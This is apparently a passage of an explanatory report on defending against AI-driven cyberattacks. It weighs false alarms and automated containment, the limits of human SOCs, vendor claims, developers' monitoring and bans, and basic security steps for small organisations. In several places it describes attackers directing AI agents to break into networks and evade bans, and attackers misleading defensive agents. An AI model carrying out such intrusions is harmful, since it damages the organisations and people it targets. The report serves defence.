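At the highest false-alarm rate, the organization would need 21 analysts working eight-hour days just to check alarms. If software disconnected a different machine after each alarm, about 1,000 employees or services a day would lose their connection for no reason. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, half of the disconnections would be mistakes.

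Some mistakes do little harm, though. At the highest rate, an automatic action is worthwhile only if stopping a real attack prevents about 100 times as much harm as a wrong action causes. Ending a suspicious login session could easily meet that standard, because logging in again takes only a minute or two. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records probably wouldn't, and software shouldn't do it automatically even at 0.001%. An attacker who knew about such a system could also trigger alarms deliberately to make the hospital's own software cause the outage.

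Palo Alto Networks' February advice fits this reasoning fairly well. The company told organizations to assign authority in advance for specific actions, such as canceling login tokens or isolating part of a cloud system. A security team can then decide before an attack which actions are safe to automate, instead of arguing about them during one.

After the ten-hour attack, Cruz and colleagues recommended a more drastic response. Software would cancel credentials, end sessions, freeze software releases and isolate cloud accounts all at once. The attacker had set up several ways back in, so closing only one would have left the others open. But this response could stop most of a company's work, so it makes sense to have a person on call who can approve it within minutes, a short delay in a ten-hour attack.

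An AI agent could reduce mistakes by checking, before anything happens to a machine, whether the employee is traveling or the IT department had scheduled a scan. If it correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about ten of the 1,000 false alarms would remain, along with nine real ones. That is roughly as good as the detector with the 0.001% rate.

This assumes the agent doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector. An attacker can also mislead the agent. The group spying on government Linux servers tried to mislead human investigators with false signs of an authorized security test. Richard Emerson of Unit 42 wants defenders to fight AI with AI, but he says people must understand the agents' reasoning well enough to notice their errors and redirect them.

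Detectors don't have to catch every malicious event either. If all ten malicious events belong to the same intrusion, and the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one of them 99.9% of the time. An organization may therefore do better with a detector that misses more events but raises far fewer false alarms. But the first event it catches may come after the attacker has taken the data.

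### Can people still respond in time?

Palo Alto Networks argues that defenders increasingly can't keep up with these attacks. Rubin told CyberScoop that existing defenses "weren't necessarily built for or prepared for these machine-speed attacks". Reed, another company representative, said in UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI gives cybercriminals machine-speed attack capability* that even large organizations with mature security operations centers were struggling and adding automation.

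Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who have nothing to sell, make a similar argument in a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expect AI agents to shorten the time defenders have at every stage of an attack and to vary their behavior, so that a pattern learned from one attack may not reveal the next. They think defenses that rely on human analysis, including patching, may soon stop working. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that researchers know almost nothing yet about how attacking agents behave in practice.

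AISI's tests on Zero Energy are the strongest evidence that basic measures won't be enough, although that network had no security team. The median run lasted long enough for people to intervene if something had alerted them. Nobody has published a comparable test with active defenders, so we don't know how often defenders would have noticed the attack.

In mid-2026, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 thought existing processes and controls were enough, but he wanted more emphasis on prevention because a SOC that relies on detection and response may not be able to handle a large increase in alerts. Klarich expected the same pressure on SOCs but stressed faster reactions.

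After the FortiGate campaign, AWS reached a conclusion close to Piazza's, that strong fundamentals are the most effective countermeasure. Its evidence is unusually direct because the attacker wrote down why attempts had failed. The agent in the DeepSeek session failed for similar reasons, one being that its targets had put web forms behind a login. Both attackers were looking for easy victims, so these cases don't show that the same defenses would stop a patient spy with a better model.

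Palo Alto Networks found that preventable gaps helped the intruder in more than 90% of breaches. This also seems to favor the basics, but we can't tell from it how many break-ins better maintenance would have prevented. Investigators who examine a breached network will nearly always find something the owner should have fixed, and we have no comparison with organizations that escaped a breach, which have gaps too. If one gap had been fixed, the attacker might have used another.

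On balance, the evidence supports doing the basic work first and automating a few safe responses. In Unit 42's cases, the median time from intrusion to data theft was two days, so a team that responds within a few hours of an alarm can still stop many attacks. Intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and responding faster would not have helped those victims until something raised an alarm. Faster response matters most for organizations that already notice intrusions early but still lose data within an hour. That group will probably grow as attackers adopt better models.

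### What needs a platform?

Organizations already have most of the tools they need to turn on multi-factor authentication, install patches, delete old accounts, restrict access to management pages and protect their code. These steps still take staff time, and large organizations with old systems may need a lot of it. Dividing a network into separate parts can also require new equipment and months of work.

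Watching every machine, combining the records and having AI investigate them usually means buying software or hiring a service. In 87% of its cases, Palo Alto Networks needed evidence from at least two sources to work out what had happened, which is a good reason to combine records. But an organization can do this with products from several vendors or through an outside monitoring company.

Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the more expensive answer. In its February press release, Palo Alto Networks (2026) presented its recommendations as parts of "a unified platform approach". Klarich called the company's own SOC product the gold standard, and the incident report recommends paying for incident responders in advance, a service Unit 42 offers. In August the company began using a restricted Anthropic model in its paid service, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends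 Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This doesn't make the advice wrong, and following much of it would benefit the company's competitors just as much. But buyers should ask for evidence that a platform stops more attacks than the same money spent on basic maintenance, and the company's published advice doesn't include that comparison.

Relying on one vendor also creates risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Covering every machine, which is Klarich's goal, would catch more intruders, but one bad update or mistaken containment rule could then affect every machine. Organizations that automate their responses should introduce changes gradually and keep a way to reverse them that doesn't depend on the same product.

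### What can AI developers and governments do?

AI developers can monitor how customers use their models and ban those who attack networks. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting hacking requests and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It updated the classifiers again after studying 832 banned accounts, this time to detect signs of the highest-risk attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so monitoring catches some attackers, but the number it misses is unknown.

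A ban can interrupt any stage of an attack that still needs the model, but it can't remove an intruder who already has a working password. A banned attacker can also switch to another company's model, and the FortiGate attacker already used two AI services. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), its account of the Cairn campaign, carries the tag "DeepSeek", which suggests that the attackers used a model from that company. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a ban can't stop anyone who runs one privately.

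Restricted release gives defenders time with a powerful model before criminals get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that only one of Anthropic's misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone used a model's outputs to train another model. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because only selected customers used Mythos and Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended. Attackers may also have used these models without Anthropic noticing.

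The advantage probably lasts only a few months, judging by how closely open-weight models have followed the best closed ones. Defenders benefit only if they use those months to fix the flaws the models find. Many would waste much of that time, given how few of the flaws known to be exploited were fully fixed by the organizations in Verizon's data. Restricted access also favors organizations that can pay for a service like Unit 42's, while small software makers may have to wait.

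Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the work for developers, defenders and governments into delaying the spread of dangerous abilities, defending targets, detecting attacks and disrupting attackers. They want detection to have priority because defenders can't adapt to or disrupt an attack they haven't noticed. Their main proposals are:

- Agents that connect to critical infrastructure would carry an identity that the operator can verify. Malicious agents could pretend to be people or steal an identity, but honest agents would be easier to rule out.
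- Governments would fund decoy systems, known as honeypots, that attract attacking agents. Employees have no reason to use a decoy, so it should raise few false alarms and would also show researchers how the agents behave.
- AI companies would report attacks in a standard format and share them through an international exchange. This could reveal an attack that someone had divided among several models, which no single company would recognize.

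Sharing looks the most useful of these in the short term, because attackers already combine models from different companies. None of the proposals lets a developer observe a model running on the attacker's own hardware. Decoys would still work in that case, since they record what an agent does to a target, whichever model directs it.

Governments can also remove easy targets. Since April 2024, Britain has banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices. The law doesn't cover most business equipment, and it can't stop owners from choosing weak passwords. But a similar rule for office firewalls that also required two-factor authentication to be on by default would protect many organizations that never read security advice.

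### Where should a small organization start?

A small organization usually has no SOC, and it can't respond to alarms at three in the morning. It will get more from preventing easy break-ins and being able to recover. A sensible order would be:

1. Turn on a second proof of identity for email, remote access and every administrator account.
2. Take the management pages of firewalls and other devices off the internet, or allow connections only from known addresses. Replace default and reused passwords.
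3. Switch on automatic updates, starting with anything that outsiders can reach, and replace devices that no longer get them.
4. Keep a backup that nobody can change or delete from the office network, and practice restoring it.
5. Delete unused accounts, and don't use an administrator account for everyday work.

The first two steps address the weaknesses exploited in the FortiGate campaign. Backups come fourth because they don't keep attackers out, but they can help a victim avoid paying a ransom. About 41% of victims in Palo Alto Networks' report could restore their systems without paying, while attackers damaged the backups in 26% of extortion cases. Backups don't stop criminals from publishing stolen data, so organizations should also delete sensitive records they no longer need.

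Many small firms leave all of this to an outside IT company. Some of the FortiGate devices appeared to belong to such companies, and an attacker who breaks into an IT company may reach its customers too. A firm that relies on one should ask whether the provider has taken the same five steps on its own systems, and who will answer the phone during an attack. Once those things are in place, an outside team to watch for intruders is probably the best next purchase.
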